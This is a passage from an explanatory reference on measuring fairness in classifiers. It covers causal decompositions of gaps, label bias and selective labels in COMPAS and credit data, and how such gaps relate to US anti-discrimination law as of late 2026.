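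In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a test called counterfactual fairness, which covers both direct and indirect paths. A model is counterfactually fair if a person's prediction would be the same in a world where their sensitive attribute had a different value (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*).

Suppose that belonging to group A instead of group B raises a person's savings by €2,000, and that a lender approves anyone with at least €6,000, without knowing the group. An applicant from group B has saved €5,000. The calculation has three steps:

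1. Use the record to estimate what is particular to this applicant. Here that is the €5,000 in savings, which includes no boost from group A.
2. Change the applicant's group to A.
3. Recalculate everything that the group affects. Savings become €7,000, and the lender approves the loan.

The lender passes the flip test because it never sees the group, but it fails counterfactual fairness. Some papers blur this distinction. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the flip rate as a variant of counterfactual fairness that keeps all other factors fixed, but keeping them fixed leaves out every indirect path.

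#### Splitting a gap by path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, give a formula for splitting a demographic parity gap into the three kinds of path, which they credit to Zhang and Bareinboim. It is easiest to follow as a sequence of four selection rates, here with invented figures:

| | Selection rate |
|---|---|
| Group B, as it is | 40% |
| Group B, if the model treated its members as group A but their other features stayed the same | 43% |
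| Group B, if the features that group membership affects changed as well | 52% |
| Group A, as it is | 60% |

The total gap is 20 points. The direct effect is 3 points (the rise from 40% to 43%), the indirect effect is 9 points (the rise from 43% to 52%), and the confounded part is the remaining 8 points.

Anyone with access to the model can measure the direct effect by switching the attribute for everyone in group B and recording the change in the selection rate. This is a flip test that takes the direction of the changes into account. The third rate is much harder to estimate, because nobody observes what members of group B would have earned or saved in group A.

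*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a similar split for equalized odds. Among people with the same recorded outcome, it divides the difference in error rates between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. A lender that applies one cut-off to everyone can therefore have a large equalized odds gap with no direct part.

Splitting a gap into paths does not show which paths are acceptable. In Plečko and Bareinboim's scheme, a path that society considers discriminatory should have no effect on the prediction, while an acceptable path should have the same effect on the prediction as on the recorded outcome. The scheme leads to demographic parity if no path is acceptable and to calibration if every path is. Many real disputes fall in between. For example, people agree that a lender must not use sex directly but disagree about employment history.

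#### Results for COMPAS and Credit

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim applied this approach to the COMPAS data. They compared white defendants with everyone else and predicted reoffending within two years. They treated age and sex as confounders, and earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge as features that race may affect. They trained neural networks with different combinations of the three effects removed and compared the gaps. Because the result depends on the order of removal, they averaged over all six orders.

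Removing the indirect effect reduced the gap by about 5 points, and removing the confounded part reduced it by about 3. The direct effect did not contribute significantly to the predictions. Removing the indirect effect also lowered AUROC by about 12 points, because earlier offences are among the best predictors of reoffending.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) breaks down the confounded part. It estimates that differences in age and sex lowered the rate for white defendants by 2.6 points, 2.2 from age and 0.4 from sex.

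These results describe networks trained on the COMPAS data. Rho and colleagues instead studied the scores that Northpointe sold to courts. They found a positive confounded effect of changing race to African-American, and a negative direct effect of changing age from young to old. Both studies therefore suggest that confounding explains part of the difference between racial groups, though they define the groups differently.

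Plečko and Bareinboim also analysed the original table of card holders behind Credit, comparing women with men. The direct and confounded effects on predicted default were close to zero. Removing the indirect effect, which ran through education, marital status, employment and financial history, reduced the gap by 1.5 points. We can infer little from these figures about the 11.8-point gap on the Credit graph, because that gap compares age groups and comes from a different model with added links.

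#### What the split assumes

The split depends on the diagram being correct. Plečko and Bareinboim assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the variables on a path and the outcome. That is a strong assumption for COMPAS. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) draws a diagram in which race is connected to recorded reoffending through neighbourhood, because police pay more attention to some neighbourhoods than to others. The data do not include neighbourhood, so an analysis could assign its effect to the wrong path.

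Even recorded variables can be hard to place in a causal diagram. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, which group membership does not affect. But if discrimination in housing influences where people live, zip code belongs on an indirect path. Reclassifying it would turn a confounded effect into an indirect one, even though the data stay the same.

When the data cannot determine an effect exactly, Rho and colleagues calculate a range for it. Their method finds all the diagrams that fit the data, discards those that contradict what experts know, and estimates the effect under each of the rest. The range can be wide, but it shows how much the answer depends on assumptions.

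### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some critics reject the idea behind these diagrams. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if people could in principle manipulate it. An experimenter can give a patient a drug or withhold it, but cannot assign a race to a defendant. It is also unclear what changing a defendant's race would involve. A defendant born into another racial group might have had different parents, schools and neighbours, and might hardly count as the same person.

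A deeper objection from Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann is that features such as the subjects women tend to study are partly what makes sex a social category, not separate effects of it. If so, a diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of department misrepresents the relationship, and a researcher cannot change one while holding the other fixed.

A common reply is to study what the decision-maker perceives. Researchers have sent employers identical job applications under different names, which changes the applicant's apparent race without changing anyone's actual race. The flip test similarly changes one column of a classifier's input, so its result has a clear meaning however race and sex are defined. The objections are much more serious for the indirect effect, which depends on what a person's income or criminal record would have been in another group. In both of Plečko and Bareinboim's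 examples, the indirect effect was the largest part of the gap.

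## Can the recorded base rates themselves be trusted?

Recorded base rates are a weak guide to how two groups really differ. Police miss many crimes, and the share they miss varies by place and offence. Lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Credit files also hold more useful information about some groups than others, which can produce a gap even when base rates are equal. Better evidence comes from studies that use the near-random assignment of cases to judges and from experiments with invented job applicants, both of which found unequal treatment.

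### When the label is wrong

Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group reoffend after release. In each group, a classifier flags 35 of the reoffenders and 10 of the others as high risk. Police later arrest 40 of the reoffenders in group A but only 30 in group B, and whether a reoffender is arrested does not depend on whether the classifier flagged them. A researcher who uses arrest as the outcome would get the figures in the last two columns.

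| | True outcomes, both groups | Arrest records, A | Arrest records, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 28% | 34% |
| Share of flagged people with the outcome | 78% | 62% | 47% |

The classifier makes the same mistakes in both groups, but the equalized odds gap calculated from the records is 6 points. Errors in the labels produce this gap because equalized odds sorts people by label before comparing them. The demographic parity gap does not use the label, so it is zero with either the true or the recorded labels. But a classifier trained on these arrests would learn to give group B lower risk scores, and the label errors would then affect its decisions and its demographic parity gap.

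#### Which crimes lead to an arrest?

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how far the outcomes in criminal justice datasets are from the behaviour courts care about. Many tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, which officials often call "flight risk". But surveys suggest that people miss court because of work, transport and scheduling problems, which are more common among poorer defendants. In the COMPAS data, the two-year follow-up also counts arrests made after the defendant's case had closed, when the pretrial decision no longer mattered.

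The Bail label probably records return to prison, which depends on even more decisions. Police have to make an arrest, a prosecutor has to bring a case and a court has to impose a prison sentence. People on parole are also under closer supervision, so officials are more likely to notice what they do.

The direction of the error depends on the crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black people for drug offences at more than twice the rate. Drug arrests would therefore overstate how often Black people commit these offences relative to white people.

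Violent crime shows a different pattern. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Overall, 56% of incidents with a white offender led to an arrest, compared with 42% of those with a Black offender.

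| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference is geographical. In Memphis, 89% of simple assault offenders were Black and 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% of offenders were Black and the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Comparing offenders within each state reduces the average gap for simple assault from 13 points to 6.

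The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes with Black victims, or that people in heavily policed Black neighbourhoods may be less willing to cooperate with them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out crimes that nobody reported, and some police forces may not have submitted incidents that ended without an arrest.

A risk model trained on rearrests for assault could therefore underestimate reoffending by Black people, while one trained on drug arrests could overestimate it. The label in most recidivism datasets mixes many kinds of crime, so it can't be used alone to tell which error is larger. Fewer than a third of recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a model that predicts rearrest will also badly underestimate how many rapists of either race commit another rape.

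#### How much error would change a finding?

Fogliato and colleagues also calculated how label error would affect the COMPAS dispute, in which ProPublica pointed to unequal error rates and Northpointe to equally reliable high-risk labels. They supposed that some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested and, for simplicity, treated the records of Black defendants as correct. If these hidden recidivists made up 12% of all white defendants, both groups would have a true reoffending rate of about 51%.

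The effect depends on how COMPAS had labeled these people. Let N be the share of white defendants with no recorded arrest, F the share who had no recorded arrest but a higher-risk label, h the share who were hidden recidivists, and h₁ the part of h with a higher-risk label. The true false positive rate is

(F − h₁) / (N − h)

because hidden recidivists do not belong among the non-reoffenders at all. ProPublica's counts give F = 14.2% and N = 60.6%. If COMPAS had labeled every hidden recidivist low risk, h₁ would be zero and the true rate would be 14.2 / 48.6, or 29%. The table applies the same reasoning to the other measures and to two more assumptions about h₁.

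| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reoffended, among those labeled higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All hidden recidivists labeled low risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| Hidden recidivists labeled like recorded ones | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All hidden recidivists labeled higher risk | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |

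Both error-rate gaps remain at this cut-off under all of these assumptions, even though the true offending rates are now equal. If COMPAS had labeled hidden recidivists the same way as recorded ones, perhaps the most natural assumption, the false positive gap would grow from 21 points to 29.

Northpointe's defence is much more fragile. On the same assumption, 77% of white defendants with a higher-risk label would have reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with that label, so the label would indicate a different risk for each group. COMPAS would also fail a standard statistical test of calibration if 20 white defendants, fewer than 1% of the total for that group, were hidden recidivists and all had a score of 8. This is a worst case, because the researchers chose the score where the two groups' rearrest rates already differed most. In another test, COMPAS could fail if 4% of white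 defendants were hidden recidivists and was certain to fail at about 7%.

Label error can also make a sound tool look miscalibrated. A risk score built for a study of Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to treat the races differently, because white offenders were less likely than Black offenders with the same score to have a new arrest on record. The score would pass the calibration test if 1,001 more white offenders, about 7% of all white reoffenders, had reoffended without being arrested.

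These results assume that police missed more crimes by white people. For assault and robbery, arrest rates suggest the opposite. If instead 10% of Black defendants had reoffended without being recorded, and COMPAS had labeled them high risk as often as it did recorded recidivists, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 38%. The gap with white defendants would shrink from 21 points to 14. Correcting an equalized odds gap for missed crimes therefore requires knowing which group's crimes the police missed more often.

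### Outcomes that nobody observed

A lender learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan. This creates the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes enter the data. The German and Credit datasets contain only people whom a lender had already accepted.

When repayment is recorded only for approved applicants, a problem known as selective labels, a group can look safer because the lender was stricter with it. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. In each group, 40 have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 30 have a 0.7 chance and 30 have a 0.5 chance. A loan officer judges these chances correctly from interviews but does not record them. The officer approves people in group A with a chance of at least 0.7, but people in group B only with a chance of 0.9. The expected repayment rate among approved applicants is then about 81% in group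 A and 90% in group B, although it would be 72% in both groups if everyone were approved.

| Outcome in the data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, among all applicants | 72% | 72% |
| Repaid, among approved applicants | 81% | 90% |
| Repaid, with refused applicants counted as defaulters | 57% | 36% |
| Approved by the loan officer | 70% | 40% |

A model trained only on the approved applicants would score group B as 9 points safer, although the groups are identical and the officer discriminated against B. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, call this bias reversal. They proved that, when earlier decision-makers used information missing from the data, greater bias against a group makes the resulting model more favourable to that group. In their main example, if police search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those searches finds contraband,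 and a model trained on the results gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores.

The result depends on what the model learns to predict. If researchers train it on the officer's approvals, or count refused applicants as defaulters, it learns the officer's bias, as the last two rows of the table show. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the outcome contains no label bias. If police fabricated evidence against Black pedestrians, the search records could instead overstate how often those pedestrians carried contraband.

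#### Why an equal opportunity gap may not carry over to applicants

Suppose the officer had recorded each applicant's chance of repayment, and a new classifier approves everyone whose chance is 0.9. In each group, it approves 36 of the 72 applicants who would repay. Its true positive rate is 50% in both groups, so there is no equal opportunity gap.

A researcher with data only on past borrowers would get a different result. In group A, 57 past borrowers repaid, and the classifier would approve 36 of them, or 63%. In group B, 36 repaid, and it would approve all of them. The equal opportunity gap would appear to be 37 points in favour of B. Closing it would require approving more people from A or fewer from B, which would put group B at a real disadvantage when its members had already faced the stricter officer.

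Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, simulated 100,000 loan applicants and set separate cut-offs for two groups so that the true positive rates were equal among past borrowers. At every cut-off for the advantaged group, the disadvantaged group's cut-off was higher than it would have been with data on every applicant. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted in this way remains unfair to the group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged.

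The apparent contradiction with Rambachan and Roth arises because the two papers study different problems. Bias reversal concerns the risk scores of an ordinary model that lacks some of the information behind earlier decisions. Kallus and Zhou's simulation starts with correct scores and shows what goes wrong when researchers equalize error rates on an unrepresentative sample.

Kallus and Zhou suggest giving more weight to borrowers who resemble the applicants the lender usually refused. This requires the features of a representative set of applicants, though not their outcomes. The German and Credit datasets have no such records, so researchers cannot use the method on them. They also cannot tell whether younger borrowers in German defaulted more often because young applicants were riskier or because the bank accepted them on easier terms.

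#### Sampling bad loans is easier to correct

The oversampling of bad loans in the German dataset is a less serious problem than selective labels, because it multiplies each group's odds of default by the same factor and so leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In the dataset, the odds of a bad loan were 1.95 times as high for borrowers aged 25 or under as for older ones, and the ratio would be the same for all the bank's accepted borrowers, apart from sampling error. No similar calculation can show whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

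#### Time in jail

In criminal justice data, a jail sentence can hide whether someone would have reoffended, because people in jail have little opportunity to commit a crime that would count. The balancing experiment used a subset of the Wisconsin court records that Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) compiled in *WCLD*. Because of this problem, they treated the outcome as missing if the sentence was longer than 180 days.

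A person who serves a full 180-day sentence spends about a quarter of the two-year follow-up period in jail. If courts gave one group more sentences just below the limit, that group would have less time to reoffend and its recorded base rate would fall. Ash and colleagues also provide a version of the outcome that extends the follow-up period by the length of the sentence, but they warn that this makes the outcome depend even more on the judge. They could not use the time actually served because no source records it for every defendant in Wisconsin.

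### When a lender knows less about one group

Even when outcomes are recorded correctly and completely, the records can be more informative about applicants in one group than in another. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 50% chance, so the base rate is 70% in both. In group A, credit files separate the two kinds of applicant perfectly. In group B, the files contain less information, and 10 people of each kind look like the other kind.

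The lender scores each applicant at the correct repayment rate for people with similar files. The scores are 0.90 and 0.50 in group A. In group B they are 0.82 and 0.58, because each set of people with similar files includes a few applicants who belong in the other set. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone.

| Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
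|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 83 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 13 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 64 |

None of these gaps comes from a difference in base rates. Thin files pull group B's scores towards the average, which helps the group when the lender is lenient and hurts it when the lender is strict. With the middle cut-off, the same number of people in each group get a loan, but more of the loans in group B go to people who default, and more of the people in group B who would repay are refused.

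In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson report that US credit scores show this kind of difference, predicting default less precisely for historically under-served groups. They attribute this mainly to credit files that contain less useful information, not to scoring models that fit these groups badly. They estimate that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals. If so, a different algorithm applied to the same files could do little about that half, while new information, such as rent payment records, might help.

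Better algorithms can also benefit some groups more than others. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared traditional models of mortgage default with machine learning models, which can find more complicated patterns. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

Age can have similar effects. Kallus and Zhou mention studies suggesting that credit scores disadvantage younger people and recent immigrants because the formulas use the number of accounts a person has. Researchers who find an age gap on Credit could check whether the data are less informative about some age groups by measuring how well the model ranks people within each group.

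### What judges in New York revealed

Courts also face the selective labels problem, because nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull worked around this problem in New York City, where cases are assigned to bail judges almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others.

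Suppose, for example, that for judges who release 70% of a group's defendants, 20% of those released miss court or face a new arrest. The figure is 22% for judges who release 80% and 24% for judges who release 90%. Extending this linear trend suggests that it would be 26% for a judge who released everyone, which is an estimate of the group's true base rate, including the people whom judges usually detain.

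The estimate can also be used to calculate error rates that are missing from the court's records. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and 22% of those released miss court or face a new arrest, that is 17.6 people. If 26 of the 100 would have done so if released, the judge released 68% of those 26 and 84% of the other 74. Arnold and colleagues used this approach for Black and white defendants so that they could compare release rates among people who would have behaved the same way.

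Judges' release rate was about 7 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of this gap to discrimination and only the rest to different base rates of risk.

Their definition of discrimination is broad, however. It covers any difference in release rates between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, even when the difference arises because judges use race, or something related to it, to predict risk accurately. In effect, it adds together the gaps in the two error rates. A judge who applied one cut-off to correct risk estimates could therefore count as discriminating under this definition, for the same reason that a lender with a single cut-off can have an equalized odds gap. Arnold and colleagues also modeled the judges' decisions and found evidence of both racial bias and accurate but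 unequal prediction.

The method does not correct label bias, since its outcome still depends on missed court dates and arrests. It also assumes that the pattern continues beyond the most lenient judges. Researchers cannot apply it to German, Bail or Credit, because it requires data on the people who were refused or detained and a record of who made each decision.

### What invented job applicants revealed

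Audit studies send employers matched job applications from invented applicants. They avoid the need to estimate base rates because the applicants in each group are made equally qualified, so a difference in how often employers call them back is evidence of different treatment. The demographic parity gap in an audit study therefore comes close to measuring discrimination, which it cannot do in data on real borrowers.

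*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tests a common way of making classifiers fairer, using data from an earlier audit of age discrimination. The audit's researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, for applicants aged about 30, 50 or 65. Employers called back 19% of the youngest applicants and 14% of the two older groups combined.

Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to predict callbacks, as an employer might to automate screening. They then deleted older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. To test the classifiers, they selected the 16% of applicants with the highest predictions and compared false positive rates, meaning how often the classifier selected applicants labeled as rejected.

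The recorded callbacks were themselves discriminatory, so the researchers also made a repaired set of test labels:

1. They trained a model to predict each applicant's chance of a callback at either age.
2. They used the difference between the two predictions to estimate how much age had affected the employer's decision.
3. They removed callbacks from younger applicants and gave callbacks to older ones, guided by these estimates, until the rates were equal.

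On the recorded labels, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on the balanced data appeared to favour older applicants by 3.1 points, but on the repaired labels it favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. For a neural network, the gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%. Balancing the callback rates had not removed the employers' preference for younger people from the training data, because many individual labels still reflected it.

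When Sariola and colleagues also repaired the training labels, the random forest's gap fell from 4.2 points to 1.7, and its ranking accuracy (AUROC) fell by about 1 point. All the models were weak, probably because the résumés were deliberately similar. Those trained on the original data had an AUROC below 60%.

The exact size of these gaps is uncertain. The repaired labels are estimates, since nobody knows which applicants a fair employer would have called. The published procedure also gives callbacks to the older applicants whom age seems to have affected least, although its stated aim requires giving them to those affected most. This may be a misprint.

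Making the callback rates equal requires changing about 408 labels in each age group. With the predictions held fixed, those changes could not move the gap in false positive rates by as much as 6 points. The random forest's gap moved by 7.3 points, so something besides the test labels probably differed between the two evaluations. The paper therefore supports the claim that biased labels can hide a disparity more strongly than it supports the estimate that the hidden disparity is about 10 points.

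Correct labels would not remove every source of bias either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) uses an audit-style test that compares a model's scores for applications that are nearly identical except for a protected characteristic. It shows that a model can fail this test even if its training labels are unbiased. For example, changing the name on an application can alter the numerical summary the model uses to make its prediction, so equally qualified people can receive different scores.

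## Would such a gap count as discrimination in law?

Neither a demographic parity gap nor an equalized odds gap is enough to prove unlawful discrimination in the United States or the European Union. A demographic parity gap comes closer, because claims of disparate impact begin with a difference in selection rates. But the federal rules on US lending have excluded such claims since July 2026. The benchmark's comparison of people under and over 25 also does not match the age limit in those rules. A lender can break the law even when there is no gap, if its model uses an applicant's sex or race as an input.

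### What each claim has to prove

The main US law against discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to cover sex and marital status. In 1976, Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age, according to the notes to *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

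A claim of disparate treatment can rest on direct evidence, such as a written policy, a loan officer's remark or a variable in a model. Without such evidence, the applicant can point to similar people from another group who got the loan. The lender need not dislike the group. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless other law makes an exception. A lender who uses sex only because it helps predict repayment still breaks this rule.

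A US lender could not use the networks that Agarwal and colleagues trained on the German credit dataset, however small their gaps, because the inputs included the column for sex. That column also records marital status, and lenders must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards.

Applicants also have a right to the specific reasons for a refusal, which can help them find evidence of discrimination. A graph convolutional network (GCN) on the German credit dataset gives a borrower's own record a weight of about 2%, so an accurate explanation of its decisions would mostly be about other borrowers.

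A claim of disparate impact does not require proof of intent. It has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a policy and shows that it harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another policy would meet the need as well with less disparity.

Until 2026, the official comments on Regulation B contained the same elements. They gave the example of a minimum income requirement for overdrafts, which might exclude more women than men but would probably be lawful if income was related to creditworthiness.

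The lender at the start of this reference approved 62% of group A and 50% of group B, and that 12-point gap would be evidence of a disparity. The lender could answer that the classifier predicts repayment. An applicant could then point to another classifier that is equally accurate and has a smaller gap. Comparisons between models can provide this evidence. On the Credit dataset, for instance, Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues found gaps of 7.4 and 0.9 points for two models with almost the same balanced accuracy.

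However, an impact claim about approvals has to compare applicants, and German and Credit contain only people whom a lender had already accepted. The plaintiff must also point to a policy that produced the disparity, because the US Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that a statistical disparity alone is not enough.

Equalized odds does not correspond to any of the three steps. The closest legal idea comes from employment law, where courts may compare only people qualified for the job. An equal opportunity gap similarly compares only people who repaid. But an employer can check qualifications before hiring, whereas a lender learns who repays only after making the loan.

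### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for a disparity comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group in employment. They do not apply to age discrimination, and they set no threshold for lending.

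The ratio and the demographic parity gap use the same two selection rates:

ratio = lower rate / higher rate = 1 − gap / higher rate

A policy therefore fails when the gap is more than a fifth of the higher rate. A gap that passes for a lender who approves most people can fail for one who approves few.

| Rates compared | Difference | Ratio | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's approvals, 62% and 50% | 12 points | 0.81 | No |
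| A stricter lender's approvals, 10% and 7% | 3 points | 0.70 | Yes |
| The first lender's refusals, 38% and 50% | 12 points | 0.76 | Yes |

The stricter lender has a quarter of the first lender's gap but fails the test. In the last row, counting refusals instead of approvals leaves the difference unchanged but moves the ratio across the threshold. The rule is meant for favourable outcomes, so on a recidivism dataset whose positive label is a new crime, researchers should compare the share of each group labelled low risk.

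On the German dataset, the rule gives different results for two models that Qian and colleagues compared. Their GCN approved about 72% of borrowers, with a gap of 36.7 points between groups, so the ratio of approval rates is about 0.6 whichever group it favoured. Their multilayer perceptron approved about 92%, with a gap of 7.3 points and a ratio of about 0.92.

The ratio does not account for sample size, which the guidelines address separately by allowing for statistical significance and small numbers. Courts often look for a difference of at least two or three standard errors. With 100 people in each group, the first lender's 12-point gap is only 1.7 standard errors, so it would be weak evidence even if the ratio were below 0.8.

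Some software adds to the confusion by giving the ratio a legal name. AIF360, for example, calls it "disparate impact", although a low ratio is evidence only for the first step of a disparate impact claim.

### Disparate impact in US lending in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Federal Register, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, 2025). The order required all agencies to give enforcement a low priority (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but the agencies could change their own regulations and decide which cases to bring.

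The CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B that November. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal without changes in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. By then the agency had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

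The legal argument is about the wording of ECOA, which forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. When interpreting other statutes, the Supreme Court has relied on phrases about results, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The CFPB found no such phrase in ECOA and concluded that the Act covers only disparate treatment.

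Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Their best textual argument is that the Supreme Court held in 2015 that another section of the Fair Housing Act, on property loans, covers disparate impact even though it also lacks a phrase about results. The CFPB replied that a neighbouring exemption for appraisers would be pointless unless Congress had expected impact claims under that section, and that ECOA has no similar exemption.

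The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. One federal appeals court found that it does, another found the same in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two more assumed it without deciding. The CFPB objected that none of these courts had analysed the text closely. The agency's own reading does not settle the question, because courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute since 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

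On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts, as Rouzer announced. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Impact claims can also still be brought outside ECOA. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws remain unchanged. The federal rule therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans and other lending not secured by a home. The Credit dataset covers only card holders, so a similar gap at a US card company would now be hard to challenge except under state law, or in a court that rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

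#### Proxies after the rule

Lenders remain liable for neutral criteria that they use as proxies, but only if they designed or applied them intentionally to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A zip code that a learning algorithm uses only because it improves predictions is a proxy in the statistical sense but not necessarily in the legal one. A lender who chose zip codes to avoid Black applicants would still be liable.

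An industry group asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment. The agency declined and left the question to the courts. So a large gap could still support a claim, together with evidence about why the lender built the model as it did.

### Does the age comparison match a protected category?

ECOA protects applicants of any age who can legally sign a contract, so a loan officer may not refuse a 24-year-old just for being young. The officer may consider age only to interpret other facts, such as a short employment history, which means less in someone who has just started work.

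Statistical scoring has different rules. Regulation B allows a scoring system to use age directly if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". If the system awards points by age, people aged 62 or over must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. A lender may also use one scorecard for people in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else.

A lender could therefore lawfully give people under 25 fewer points because they default more often, as they do in the Credit dataset. To test compliance, researchers would have to compare the points given to people aged 62 or over with those given to younger people. The benchmark puts the older people in the same group as 30-year-olds, which could hide a penalty against them.

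US credit card companies also generally can't issue a card to a person under 21 who has no independent means to pay and no one to share responsibility, according to the CFPB's *Can a credit card company consider my age*.

A lender could show that a score is still sound by comparing the share of late payers in each band of scores, which is one of the checks the official comments suggest. This resembles a calibration test on all borrowers together. The comments do not require lenders to repeat it for each group.

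### Equal protection and COMPAS

ECOA does not apply to criminal courts. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal effects by race violate the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection only if there was a discriminatory purpose. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia, which found that killers of white victims were more likely to be sentenced to death. The Court assumed that the study was valid but rejected his claim because the study did not prove a discriminatory purpose in his case.

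A legal claim based on the 21-point equalized odds gap that ProPublica found for COMPAS would face the same obstacle. Using race as an input is legally much more serious, because the state must then show that it needs to do so for a compelling reason. The Bail graph includes race as an input, so a court that adopted such a model would have a constitutional problem even if the model's gaps were zero.

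The leading case on COMPAS, *State v. Loomis* (2016), was about due process. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent, and the judge mentioned his high-risk COMPAS scores when imposing a six-year prison term. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because the program's workings were secret, that the scores described groups instead of an individual, and that they took sex into account.

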